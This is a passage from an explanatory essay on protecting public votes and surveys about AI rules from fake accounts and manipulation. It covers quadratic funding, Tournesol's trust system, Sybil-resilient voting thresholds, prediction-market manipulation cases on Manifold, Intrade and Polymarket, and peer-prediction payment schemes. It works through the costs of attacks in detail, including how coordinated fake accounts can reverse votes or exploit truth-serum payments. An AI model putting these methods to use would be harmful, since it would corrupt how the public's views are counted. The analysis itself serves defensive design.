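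The discount works very well against a few accounts with a lot of money. If two accounts each give $1 million to a project they own together, they get a $2 million match under the original formula, before any limit on the pool. With M set at $1, they get less than $2.

It is much less effective against many cheap accounts. A group of k coordinated accounts can extract at most k(k − 1)M, a limit that roughly quadruples when k doubles. With M at $1, the 100 accounts that give $1 each still qualify for $4,950, half of the original match. If the attacker spreads the same $100 over 200 accounts, the match rises to about $13,300. So the organiser still needs an identity check, and Buterin suggests a smaller M for accounts with weaker verification.

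This protection also reduces funding for projects whose honest donors share a cause. Suppose 100 environmentalists each give $1 to the same ten climate projects. With M at $1, each project qualifies for $900. If the same 100 people had only one project in common, that project would qualify for $4,950, more than five times as much for the same 100 donations of $1.

A reader raised this objection under Buterin's post, and Buterin agreed that the rule discriminates against genuinely strong preferences more than the original does. He argued that this can be good because close-knit groups can already organise and need less help than people who rarely cooperate. This is a reasonable way to divide a subsidy, but it is harder to defend as a way to find out what people value. Another reader suggested giving less weight to voters who had agreed in past polls. In a series of votes on AI, this could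 reduce the influence of a religious minority whose members agree on most questions because they share a tradition.

### How Tournesol spreads trust

Tournesol's users pick two YouTube videos and say which one the site should recommend more widely, on a scale from −10 to 10. More than 10,000 active users have made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022, revised in 2024) describes the scoring system in detail. The system has no central identity check and relies on email addresses and on users vouching for one another.

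An email address at the World Health Organization or the Swiss university EPFL makes its owner a trusted user, because these institutions normally give each person only one. A Gmail or Proton address doesn't earn that status, since anyone can open several. *Tournesol*, an earlier version of the paper, says the site's managers maintain the list of trusted domains by hand and publish it. In Douceur's terms, each employer or university on the list acts as a trusted agency.

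Users can also vouch that someone else is a human with only one active account. Trust runs from 0 to 1, and a user's score is

trust = starting trust + 0.8 × (sum of vouches received)

with a maximum of 1. Starting trust is 1 for a trusted address and 0 otherwise. A vouch is worth the voucher's own trust divided by five plus the number of people that person has vouched for. If a fully trusted user vouches for one person, that person gets 0.8 × 1/6, or about 0.13. If the same user vouches for 1,000 fake accounts, each gets less than 0.001.

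The fakes could then vouch for one another, but Hoang and colleagues prove that one user's vouches can change everyone's trust by a combined total of at most four times that user's own trust. If all 1,000 fakes vouched for each other, they would hold about 3.9 units of trust between them, close to the limit of 4.

A second guarantee is that each unit of voting right can move the video's score by at most 0.1 on an internal scale. This is about 10 points for a video in the middle of the displayed range of −100 to 100. A dishonest user with full trust could have almost five units, one from their own account and the rest from fake accounts, and so move that video's score by up to about 45 points.

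Accounts with no trust also have some influence, because Tournesol's users asked for it. On each video, Tournesol tops up the weakest accounts' voting rights by a combined maximum of

2 + 0.1 × (total trust of the people who rated the video).

If the raters' trust adds up to 20, the top-up can't exceed 4, so a thousand untrusted accounts would together hold a sixth of the votes. But if only one trusted person has rated a video, two throwaway accounts get a full vote each and outvote that person. This may be common, since with 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos, the average video appears in about 11 comparisons, and one person may have made several of them.

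Attackers would also find it easier to bury a video than to promote one. To favour videos with broad approval over divisive ones, Tournesol aims to give each video roughly the score that voters holding 80% of the voting weight match or exceed. Accounts holding a fifth of the weight can therefore drag down a video that everyone else likes by placing it at the bottom of the scale. Polis's two-group threshold gave fake accounts a similar veto.

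The guarantees limit a user's influence in proportion to trust, but they don't ensure that a trusted user is honest or has only one trusted address. Someone who studies and works at listed institutions could open two trusted accounts, and a student could sell a trusted account. The limit on the score also takes individual ratings as given after the system has adjusted them for differences in how harshly users rate.

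That adjustment is less secure. Its reference group is the 100 most active users with a trust score of at least 0.1, and a single vouch from a fully trusted user can give an account that score. According to the earlier paper, Tournesol favoured accuracy over security in this step. In simulations where untrustworthy users rated everything contrary to the honest majority's general taste, stricter limits on influence gave more protection, but looser limits gave more accurate scores when most users were trustworthy.

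An AI developer could copy the design, but university staff and students would mostly decide the result. If 100 people with trusted addresses and 10,000 untrusted members of the public voted on a rule, the public's votes would have a combined weight of 12, against 100 for the trusted group. The weights also wouldn't protect the budget, because a survey farm paid $5 per account earns the same amount however little its votes count. Tournesol doesn't have this problem because its users are volunteers.

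### Requiring more than a simple majority

An organiser who knows roughly how many accounts are fake, but not which ones, can require more support for any change. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, study rules that keep the status quo unless a proposal gets enough support. They call a rule safe if fake accounts can't force a change that honest voters reject, and live if honest voters can still make a change that the fake accounts oppose.

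Shahaf and colleagues cite an earlier result by Conitzer that shows why the status quo matters. Without a status quo as the default, a voting rule that gives nobody a reason to create fake accounts must follow a unanimous vote and otherwise pick a winner at random.

Their first theorem covers a vote on one proposal. Let σ be the share of all votes that are fake. If the rule adopts the proposal only when more than

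1/2 + σ/2

of all votes favour it, and keeps the status quo otherwise, then every proposal it adopts has the support of a majority of honest voters.

The proof assumes the worst case, in which every fake account votes yes. If exactly half of the honest voters also vote yes, total support is σ + (1 − σ)/2, which equals 1/2 + σ/2. A proposal can exceed that only if more than half of the honest voters support it. With a lower threshold, a proposal could pass without a majority of honest voters.

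With 10% fakes, a proposal needs more than 55% of the vote. Out of 1,000 votes, 100 are fake and the proposal needs at least 551. If all the fakes vote yes, it still needs 451 of the 900 honest votes. If all the fakes vote no, it needs 551 honest votes, or just over 61%, so they can block a proposal that 60% of honest voters want. The 55% majority in the first section's example would fall just short even if no fakes voted.

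Once fake accounts make up one-third of the voters, they can block any proposal, even one that every honest voter supports, but they still can't force a change.

The organiser also has to know σ. Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of voters, for example by looking at their Facebook profiles, and adding a safety margin. AI has made convincing fake profiles easy to create, so the check may badly underestimate σ. If the organiser allows for 10% fake accounts but the true figure is 20%, a proposal can pass with the support of only 44% of honest voters.

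The theorem assumes that every honest person votes. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, drop that assumption and allow the abstainers to have quite different views from the voters. They prove that a rule can be both safe and live only if

3 × (share of fakes) + 2 × (share of honest abstainers) < 1,

where both are shares of everyone on the list, including the fakes. With 10% fakes, fewer than 35% can be honest people who don't vote. Many online votes would miss that by a wide margin. Meir and colleagues mention a budget vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part.

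If the honest voters are a random sample of the honest population, the requirement is only that fakes cast less than a third of the votes, which is much easier to meet. But people with strong views about AI are probably more likely to answer an open invitation, so an organiser shouldn't assume that those who stayed away would have voted the same way.

Someone also has to define the status quo. For a change to OpenAI's Model Spec, it could be the current wording. If the company has never addressed a question, its staff would have to choose the default, and the rule would then favour their choice whenever the public was closely divided.

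### The mean and the median with 10% fakes

Some questions take a number as an answer, such as how cautious a chatbot should be with medical questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose the current setting is 20, and 900 honest people and 100 fake accounts answer, with all the fakes saying 100. In one case, the honest answers are spread evenly between 40 and 60. In the other, 460 honest people say 20 and 440 say 80.

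For numerical questions, Shahaf and colleagues propose a cautious version of the median. If the median is above the current setting, the organiser drops the highest answers, up to the assumed share of fakes, and takes the median again. If this second median is no longer above the current setting, the setting stays the same. If the first median is below the current setting, the organiser does the reverse, dropping the lowest answers.

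The table gives the result from honest answers alone, then the result with the fakes included. The starting point for the cautious median is the plain median of the honest answers, and for the 55% rule it is a simple majority of them.

| Rule | Honest people mostly agree | Honest people are split |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50 → 55 | 49 → 54 |
| Median | 50 → 51 | 20 → 80 |
| Cautious median | 50 → 50 | 20 → 20 |
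| Vote on raising 20 to 50, with more than 55% needed | 50 → 50 | 20 → 20 |

The mean moves by about five points in both cases. On a scale with fixed ends, such as CoVal's, which averages ratings between −10 and 10, 10% fakes can shift the mean by at most a tenth of the scale. Without fixed ends, a single absurd answer could move it any distance.

The median is usually described as the robust choice, and fake accounts barely move it when honest people mostly agree. When honest people are split, the same number of fake accounts can move it from one camp's position to the other's. An attacker who wants a particular outcome is also most likely to target questions that divide the public.

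The last two rules resist the fake accounts in both cases only because those accounts push for a change. Suppose instead that 540 of the 900 honest people want 80, the other 360 want 20, and the fake accounts all answer 0 to prevent an increase. The plain median is 80, as the honest majority wants. The cautious median stays at 20, and the proposal to raise the setting fails, with 540 of the 551 votes it needs.

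## Prediction markets and whether betting resists manipulation

Tournesol and Gitcoin have to decide how much each account should count, whereas a prediction market counts money. People trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents suggests that traders put the chance at roughly 60%. Spending $1,000 through one account moves the price as far as spending $10 through each of 100 accounts. The market also pays no participation fee for a survey farm to collect.

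### What it costs to move a price

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, and it trades at 60 cents when the event's true probability is 60%. An attacker who wants the event to look more likely buys 1,000 contracts, and the price climbs steadily to 75 cents. The attacker pays an average of 67.5 cents each, or $675, for contracts with an expected value of $600. Traders who know the true probability can then sell 1,000 contracts as the price falls steadily back to 60 cents. They receive $675 and expect to pay out $600, so the attacker's expected loss of $75 becomes their expected profit.

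Holding the price at 75 cents costs much more. The attacker has to buy every contract that anyone offers at that price and expects to lose 15 cents on each. If other traders sell 10,000, the expected loss grows by $1,500.

This correction works only if some traders know 60% is right and have the money to act on it. Other traders may see the price jump and assume the buyer knows something they don't.

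Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, argue that a manipulator can even make the average price more accurate. In their model, traders don't know exactly which price the manipulator wants. The more uncertain they are about this, the more money an informed trader can make, so more traders become informed.

### Experiments on whether manipulation lasts

In 2006, Hanson, Oprea and Porter reported on a laboratory market in which they paid some traders to manipulate the price. According to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026), the other traders anticipated the biased orders and discounted them, so the manipulation did not reduce accuracy.

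A much larger field experiment found that manipulation can last. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, placed bets on Manifold, a website where users create and settle most of the markets themselves. Users traded in a play currency that they could convert into donations to charity. Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They raised the price by 5 percentage points in one group, lowered it by 5 in another and left the third alone.

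The bets created a gap of 10 points between the first two groups. The table shows how slowly other traders closed it.

| Time since the bets | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

These markets were small, with 27 traders on average at the time of the bet, and cheap to move, because Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market where a 5-point push would have cost more than 200 units of the play currency, or $2 in charitable donations. Many of the questions concerned AI.

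Markets with more traders recovered faster. After a week, 33% of the push had disappeared in markets with at least the median number of traders, compared with 17% in the rest. Prices also seemed to recover faster when Metaculus, another forecasting site, had the same question, since traders could compare the two forecasts. Recovery was 47% in these markets and 23% in the others, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

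Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. They pushed prices by 4 points, which cost an average of $15.72 per market. Other traders again reversed part of the change. But some of it remained on each of the six days for which the researchers had prices from every market, so real money alone did not protect these small markets from manipulation.

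### The trader who bet on Romney

An expensive attack can also keep the price from moving in a large market, at least for a few hours. Intrade, a prediction market that closed in 2013, took more than $230 million in bets on the 2012 US presidential election. *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) uses a record of every trade, with account numbers but no names. About a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney in the last two weeks came from one of the 6,300 accounts, which lost almost $7 million when Barack Obama won.

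On the afternoon of election day, Intrade had standing offers to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28% to 30% of their face value, and to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70% to 71%. Trading records later showed that most of these offers came from that account. As results arrived in the evening, Obama's price rose on Betfair, a larger exchange, but stayed near 70% on Intrade. The trader spent over $375,000 holding Intrade's prices in place for 90 minutes. When the trader stopped, Obama's price on Intrade quickly jumped to Betfair's level.

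Other traders had good reason to bet against this account but could not do so quickly enough. Buying up the wall of offers would have taken more than $100,000, and nobody could transfer money to Intrade at short notice. Obama contracts had been 5 to 10 points cheaper on Intrade than on Betfair for months. To profit from that gap without risk, a trader needed deposits on both exchanges and had to deal in two currencies.

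The trader's motive remains unknown. Someone who thought Romney would win could have bought the same contract for less on Betfair, although Americans may have found Betfair hard to use. Rothschild and Sethi consider it more plausible that the trader wanted to help Romney's fundraising, morale or turnout by making the race look closer. If so, the trader was an outcome-seeking attacker who treated the $7 million as a campaign expense. The trader lost money, but only after the price had been misleading for hours.

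### Why the results differ

The laboratory traders expected manipulation, but nobody announced the experiment on Manifold, so a 5-point rise looked like a reaction to ordinary news. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, traders who revise their beliefs towards the market price have less reason to reverse a manipulator's push to the price. In the extreme case, where traders fully adopt the market price as their belief, the effect of the push never fades.

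Earlier field studies were also less able to detect lasting effects. Rasooly and Rozzi cite one in which Rhode and Strumpf placed only 15 bets, on two related markets. In another, Colin Camerer placed bets at racetracks and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect of Camerer's bets vanished within about 20 minutes, but the race was about to start and bettors had plenty of experience with similar races.

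The studies also measured different things. A market can be easy to push and still be accurate on average. After a week, the typical price in the Manifold experiment was about 3.7 points from where it would otherwise have been. If the original prices were well calibrated, that shift adds only about 0.001 to the forecasts' average squared error, whereas always forecasting 50% gives a squared error of 0.25. But if an organiser adopts a rule when the price passes 50%, a 3.7-point push could lead to the wrong choice.

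An attacker who wants an organiser to ignore a market's forecast could try spreading a rumour that the market is rigged instead of moving its price. In an experiment reported in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), people in the role of managers made too little use of market prices when manipulators were present. Suspicion of manipulation alone also led to worse decisions.

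### Wash trading on Polymarket

Fake accounts are useful to traders who expect a reward for activity. On Polymarket, a large prediction market that runs on cryptocurrency, some people appear to have traded with partners or with themselves through many accounts, so that nobody's overall position changed. These wash trades make a market look busier than it is.

In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a study of wash trading by researchers at Columbia University and Barnard College. The January 2026 version of the study, *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* by Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), estimates that nearly 25% of all Polymarket volume since November 2022 looked like wash trading. The weekly share peaked near 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose again to about 20% in early October 2025.

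The method gives each wallet (account) a score between 0 and 1. A wallet starts with a high score if it usually closes its positions before the event is decided. The algorithm then repeatedly averages this starting score with the scores of the wallet's trading partners. A wallet that always closes its positions and trades only with others like it keeps a score of 1. If its partners all scored 0, it would drop to 0.5. This helps distinguish wash traders from professional traders, who also close positions quickly but trade with ordinary customers. Nobody can confirm the classifications, but Sirolly and colleagues found direct transfers and shared display names linking some of the wallets. Some clusters contained tens of thousands of wallets.

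Polymarket users could cheaply trade with themselves through multiple accounts, because at the time the platform neither verified identities nor charged trading fees. Many users also expected an airdrop of free tokens, like those that attracted fake donors to Gitcoin, and Polymarket confirmed in October 2025 that one would come. If the airdrop rewarded trading volume, a person with 1,000 wallets could earn more by trading among them than by forecasting well.

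Later studies found different amounts of wash trading, partly because they measured different things. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) applied the Columbia method to a selection of Polymarket's markets and flagged 13.8% of the shares traded. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) looked for wallets that traded mostly with a few partners. These were 17.7% of wallets but accounted for only 3.9% of the money spent on the purchases it studied. Counting shares gives a one-cent contract the same weight as a 99-cent contract, while counting dollars gives it almost none.

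*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) reports a median wash-trading share of 0.97% per market. This figure is a lower bound because the test detects only wallets that trade with themselves and pairs that quickly swap sides. Polymarket has also blocked direct self-trades since 2023.

Wash trading distorts a market's volume more than its price, because the same people are on both sides of the trade. But readers may take high volume as a sign that a forecast reflects many people's views. Polymarket's home page also ranked markets by their volume over the past day, so wash traders could draw attention to any question they chose.

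### Attacks on the settlement

A trader can also make money by changing the outcome that a contract pays out on. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract on whether the price of Bitcoin would rise over the next five minutes. Dai and colleagues found that large Bitcoin orders began to arrive on Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in the last ten seconds of each period. Part of the resulting price movement reversed within the next ten seconds, which suggests that the traders were not acting on real news.

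Dai and colleagues classified the tenth of periods with the most unusual late orders as manipulated. In normal periods, a side that the market gave a 90% to 100% chance of winning lost 1% of the time. When there was a late push against such a side, it lost 34% of the time. Over two months, 821 wallets made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The researchers identified these wallets by their profits, so some may have belonged to lucky traders who didn't manipulate the market.

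In August 2026, Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, which it soon calculated over the final 60 seconds, and the signs of manipulation largely disappeared. A group of 921 wallets had made $7.4 million in manipulated periods during the 79 days before the change, but they made $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Some of that drop was inevitable because the researchers had selected the wallets for their earlier profits, but luck is unlikely to explain nearly all of it.

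A computer can look up the price of Bitcoin, but for many other questions Polymarket relies on a system called UMA. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, and the answer stands if nobody challenges it within a set period, between two hours and two days. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), people dispute only about 1.5% of proposals. When they do, holders of UMA's token vote on the answer in secret, and those who vote for the losing answer forfeit some of their tokens.

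One such vote went wrong in a market where traders had bet $7 million on whether Donald Trump would secure a minerals agreement with Ukraine before April 2025. The contract settled as "yes" on 25 March, although nobody had confirmed a deal, according to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market*. Polymarket admitted that the contract had settled too soon but refused refunds, saying this was not a "market failure", CoinDesk reported.

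According to Cointelegraph, a cryptocurrency researcher alleged that one holder used three accounts to cast 5 million tokens, about 25% of the votes, to profit from a false result. Using three accounts would have given the holder no extra power, because UMA counts tokens, not accounts. The holder also could not have decided the vote alone with 25%. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, puts the threshold at 65%, which the 13 largest wallets could reach together. The five largest held 45.6% of the votes.

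Other holders may have voted "yes" because they expected it to win. Voters are penalized for disagreeing with the majority, even if the majority is wrong. When the truth is obvious, voters can expect one another to choose it. But *SoK* notes that they may be afraid to choose it once a large holder visibly backs a false answer. A secret ballot should help, unless the large holder announces its vote.

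UMA's designers intended a takeover to cost more than the attacker could gain. This is hard to guarantee because anyone can bet large sums on a contract's outcome, and someone who already owns many tokens doesn't have to buy them.

Disputes over how bets should be settled continued in 2026. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement counted as a "permanent" peace. A lawsuit reported in July alleges that Polymarket's process for deciding the truth is open to manipulation, according to *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026). In late 2025, Polymarket's traders could not agree whether opening its US platform to a few testers counted as a launch, and the $59 million bet went to a token vote, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet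 About Itself* (2025).

### A market on how AI should behave

No later event can show that one answer to "How should AI behave?" was correct, whereas it will eventually become clearer whether a peace is "permanent". The organiser of a market on how AI should behave would therefore have to settle the contracts by a poll or a vote, which an attacker would then target.

An attacker could even earn more by betting on the poll than the fake votes cost. In the first section's example, an attacker facing strong checks spent $1,010 on fake votes to reverse a 55% majority for a proposal. Suppose traders can also bet on the poll, and a contract that pays $1 if the majority votes against the proposal costs 10 cents. If the attacker can buy 2,000 of these contracts for $200 without moving the price, they pay $2,000 once the fake votes reverse the result, for a trading profit of $1,800.

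The organiser could instead offer a contract that pays a fraction of a dollar equal to the share of votes against the proposal. It would be worth 45 cents before the attack and just over 50 cents afterwards. The table compares the two contracts.

| What the contract pays | Cost of 2,000 contracts | Payout after the attack | Attacker's result, including the fake votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 if the majority votes against | $200 | $2,000 | gains $790 |
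| The share of votes against | $900 | $1,001 | loses $909 |

The second contract, much like Polymarket's averaged Bitcoin price, helps because a small push no longer turns a losing bet into a winning one. But an attacker who could buy more than about 20,000 contracts would still profit, and one who cared about the poll's result might accept a loss. The organiser could also limit the total amount bet across all accounts, since thousands of fake accounts would get around a limit for each person.

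Even an honest market of this kind would not reveal its traders' values. Someone who dislikes a proposal but expects it to pass makes money by betting that it will. Rich traders would also have more influence than poor ones. That is defensible in a forecast, where people who are wrong lose money, but much less so in a decision about whose values an AI system should follow.

### When the decision is worth more than the payment

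Some questions about AI have answers that an organiser can check later, such as whether a new rule will reduce the number of users who report harmful advice. The organiser could pay people for accurate forecasts, but the forecasters may care about the decision their forecasts influence.

*Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, by Wüthrich, York and Parkes, studies this problem using the example of a city that asks climate scientists about hurricane risk before spending money on flood barriers. A scientist with ties to a construction company gains from a higher estimate. The paper proves that no payment scheme with a limited budget can guarantee the decision the city would make if it knew the scientists' true beliefs, unless the city ignores those beliefs altogether.

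As a simplified example, suppose a common payment rule costs a forecaster $100 × d² on average for a forecast that is d away from their true belief, and the effect on the decision is worth $20 × d to them. Exaggerating by 10 percentage points (d = 0.1) costs $1 and gains $2. Some exaggeration always pays, because the penalty for a small enough lie is less than the gain. Making the penalty ten times larger reduces the most profitable exaggeration from 10 points to one. If the forecaster's stake in the decision is ten times larger instead, they do best by reporting 100%, whatever they believe.

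For a decision that depends on the average forecast, the smallest distortion that an organiser can guarantee is roughly proportional to

(γ / β) × (ℓ² / n)

where γ is the forecasters' total stake in the decision, β is the budget for accuracy payments, ℓ is how strongly the decision responds to the average and n is the number of forecasters. Doubling the budget or the number of forecasters halves the distortion, provided the total stake stays the same. Fake accounts would undermine the second remedy, because one person with 100 accounts adds nothing to the number of independent forecasters.

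Wüthrich and colleagues have a more hopeful result for forecasters who have no stake in the decision and would have to be bribed by an outsider. In that case, a large enough budget for accuracy payments can make bribery unprofitable and keep every forecast honest. The budget has to grow with what the decision is worth to the briber, so an organiser with $5,000 would struggle against a company that expects to make millions from a looser rule. The organiser could make bribery less worthwhile by giving the forecasts less influence over the decision, but honest forecasts would then have less influence too.

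## Peer prediction and paying for answers that cannot be checked

No later event can settle a question of value, so an organiser who wants to reward honest answers can only compare them with other people's answers. Peer prediction bases payments on that comparison. A survey farm should earn less than an honest person under this system, but it can earn more if it has enough coordinated accounts.

### Paying people who match

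The simplest version of peer prediction pays people when their answer matches that of another participant chosen at random. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls this output agreement. Suppose 70 people vote honestly on a rule for a chatbot, 42 for option A and 28 for option B, and each match pays $5. Someone who answers A matches 41 of the other 69 people, or 59%. Someone who answers B matches 27 of them, or 39%. A person who prefers B but thinks A will win can therefore expect to earn more by answering A. If all 70 answered A, each would collect $5 and the organiser would not learn that 28 of them prefer B.

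If 30 fake accounts are then added and all answer B, a person who answers B matches 57 of the other 99 participants (58%), while a person who answers A matches 41 (41%). The fake accounts reverse the vote, and each earns $2.88 on average, compared with $2.07 for an honest supporter of A.

### Prelec's truth serum

In 2004, Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published the Bayesian truth serum, a method that asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, rather than simply rewarding the most popular answer. MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* lists projects that apply the method to artistic judgements, medical diagnoses and political forecasts.

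A participant's score is

ln(x / y) + α × (prediction score)

where x is the share of people who gave the participant's answer and y is the geometric mean of the shares that everyone predicted for it. The prediction score adds up x × ln(p / x) over all the possible answers, where p is the participant's own prediction for each. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The organiser chooses α, the weight on predictions.

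Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain the logic with a question about exaggerating tax deductions. People who have done it tend to think it is more common than other people do. Suppose one of them believes that 60% of people exaggerate and that people who don't would guess 30%. This person expects the average prediction to fall between the two, and so expects "yes" to be more common than predicted. Someone who has not exaggerated likewise expects "no" to be more common than predicted. Both therefore expect to score best by telling the truth, even if they think they are in the minority.

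The proof assumes that participants start with the same beliefs about the population and use Bayes' rule to update them, treating their own opinion as evidence. The sample must also be large enough that no single person affects the totals. Finally, telling the truth is the best strategy only for someone who expects the others to tell the truth too, an assumption that a farm breaks.

In the vote with 30 fakes, suppose the honest participants all predict 40% for B, the true figure among them. The fakes predict 58%, which they know will be the final result. The geometric mean of the predictions for B is 44.7%, so B scores ln(58 / 44.7), or +0.26, and A scores −0.25. The table sets α at 1 and assumes the organiser pays everyone $5 plus $5 for each point.

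| Participants | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 honest people who answer A | −0.25 | −0.07 | $3.42 |
| 28 honest people who answer B | +0.26 | −0.07 | $5.97 |
| 30 fakes that answer B | +0.26 | 0 | $6.30 |

When α is 1, the scores add up to zero, so other participants' losses fund the farm's bonus. Here the people who answered A lose a total of $66, and the farm collects $39 of it.

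The farm can earn slightly more by also predicting 40%. This makes its predictions a little less accurate but makes B look more surprising, so each fake earns $6.53. Its predictions would also look exactly like everyone else's. If the organiser reduced α to 0.2, fakes that predicted only 1% for B would earn about $10.40 each.

The farm profits because honest people did not expect the attack. If they had all predicted that 58% would answer B, neither answer would have been surprising and everyone would have earned $5. An organiser can't count on such accurate predictions, since people who could predict the size of an attack would have little need for a survey to detect it.

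### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Other methods ask each person several questions and reward only the agreement that chance would not produce. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, describe one that Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed in 2013 for questions with two possible answers. Two participants gain a point if they agree on a question they both answered. They lose a point if one person's answer to a second question matches the other's answer to a third. On average, the score is

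P(agree on the same question) − P(agree on different questions).

In an example from Shnayder and colleagues, two honest people both answer A 40% of the time, both answer B 30% of the time and otherwise disagree. The table compares them with pairs that make no effort.

| What both people do | Agree on the same question | Agree on different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 70% | 50.5% | 0.195 |
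| Always answer B | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Click at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Follow a secret code | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

Thirty fake accounts that always answer B now earn nothing. This improves on the two earlier methods and would work against most careless respondents.

The last row shows how a coordinated farm gets around it. The code can be anything that varies between questions, such as answering A whenever the question has an even number of words. Accounts using such a code score nothing when paired with honest people, so the farm needs its accounts to be paired with one another often. With random pairing among 100 participants, fakes overtake honest people once there are 29 of them. With 30 fakes, a fake averages about 0.146 and an honest person about 0.136.

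An attacker who cares about only one question could follow the code on 19 others and answer B on that one, losing very little pay. Thirty accounts with identical answers to 19 questions would be easy to spot, but the farm could deliberately make a few of the answers differ.

Shnayder and colleagues extended the method to questions with more than two answers. The original version can fail on such questions because it counts only exact matches. On a rating scale, for example, when one person answers 7, another may be more likely than usual to answer either 7 or 8. Peer grades on a large online course platform had this problem. The extended method, called correlated agreement, gives credit for any pair of answers that occurs together more often than by chance. Scoring CoVal's ratings, which run from −10 to 10, would probably require this method.

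The extended method guarantees that no strategy pays more than honesty, but only if people's reports depend on nothing except their honest impressions of each question. A secret code breaks that condition. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge the problem and mention a proposed remedy, checking some answers at random against the truth. *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao et al.) shows that rewarding people for matching a trusted evaluator on a few checked answers gives stronger incentives than many peer-prediction schemes. This requires someone who can check the answers, as teaching assistants can for student essays, and nobody can do that for participants' values.

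### Whether people tell the truth for these payments

Even when honesty is a stable strategy, people may settle on another one. Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this in *Trick or Treat* (2014), using a game on MTurk. The players are children visiting a house on Halloween. One kind of house gives out M&M's 20% of the time and the other kind 70%, and both give out gummy bears otherwise. Each player secretly receives a sweet from the same house and tells a clown which sweet it was. The clown pays each player according to what everyone claimed.

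The main experiment had 1,988 players in 861 games. Most played 20 or 30 rounds with the same small group, could not talk to one another and saw a summary of earlier claims. The instructions made clear that players could claim either sweet. Each player received $1 plus their average reward per round.

| How the game paid | Games that ended with everyone claiming the same sweet | Games that ended with everyone truthful |
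|---|---|---|
| Matching claims, with the most for M&M's | about 46% on M&M's | about 5% |
| Matching claims, with equal pay for both sweets | 36% on gummy bears | under 4% |
| Four players, with unanimous claims unstable | not a stable outcome | none |
| Four players, with very low pay for unanimous claims | under 2% | none |

In the first version, players made an average of $1.13 a round, more than the 91 cents they would have made by reporting honestly. In the second, neither sweet paid more, and many groups settled on reporting gummy bears because these were slightly more common. The last two payment rules stopped most groups from agreeing on one sweet, but did not make players honest.

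Gao and colleagues also paid 411 people a flat 90 cents a round to play alone, and two-thirds were truthful throughout. Flat pay gave them no reason to lie, and telling the truth took no more effort than lying. A survey with long questions is different, because honest answers take work and people on flat pay can save time by answering carelessly. Still, the result suggests that payments meant to produce honesty can lead honest people to look for a strategy.

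Weaver and Prelec had better results with the truth serum. They asked people which names and terms they recognised from a list in which a third of the items were invented. In one experiment, 117 students answered questions about 60 items. Some earned a flat fee and others earned money according to their truth-serum scores. Within each group, some also received 25 cents for every item they claimed to know.

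| Payment | Invented items "recognised" | Real items recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 24% | 58% |
| Flat fee plus 25 cents per item claimed | 55% | 77% |
| Truth serum | 13% | 54% |
| Truth serum plus 25 cents per item claimed | 16% | 56% |

The truth serum almost cancelled the temptation to exaggerate. It also worked better than a signed oath to tell the truth in a separate test with 70 people. The oath group claimed to know 52% of the invented items, while the truth serum group claimed to know 21%.

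The experiment closest to value elicitation asked 114 people to vote on whether everyone in the study should give $4 to the US National Endowment for the Arts. Support was 44% when the vote was binding and 76% when it was hypothetical. Truth-serum payments brought the hypothetical figure down to 47%, or 50% among people who had practised with the scoring first. These percentages are rough because the four groups averaged fewer than 30 people. But most public votes on AI are closer to the hypothetical vote than to the binding one, so the inflated support that the payments reduced is relevant to them.

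Gao and colleagues knew of only one earlier experiment designed to test incentives of this kind. In that study, published in 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec emailed 5,964 American academic psychologists and asked whether they had used each of ten questionable research practices. About 2,155 responded. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not pay people individually. They told one group that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were, as measured by the truth serum, and promised the control group a donation without that condition.

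Admissions of stopping data collection early after getting the desired result rose from 15.6% to 22.5%, and admissions of presenting an unexpected finding as predicted rose from 27% to 35%. Admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6% to 1.7%, but that difference could be due to chance, and admissions of several more common practices barely changed. The higher rates are probably more accurate, since few psychologists would confess to something they had not done. But the respondents never saw their scores, so the promise alone may have produced the effect.

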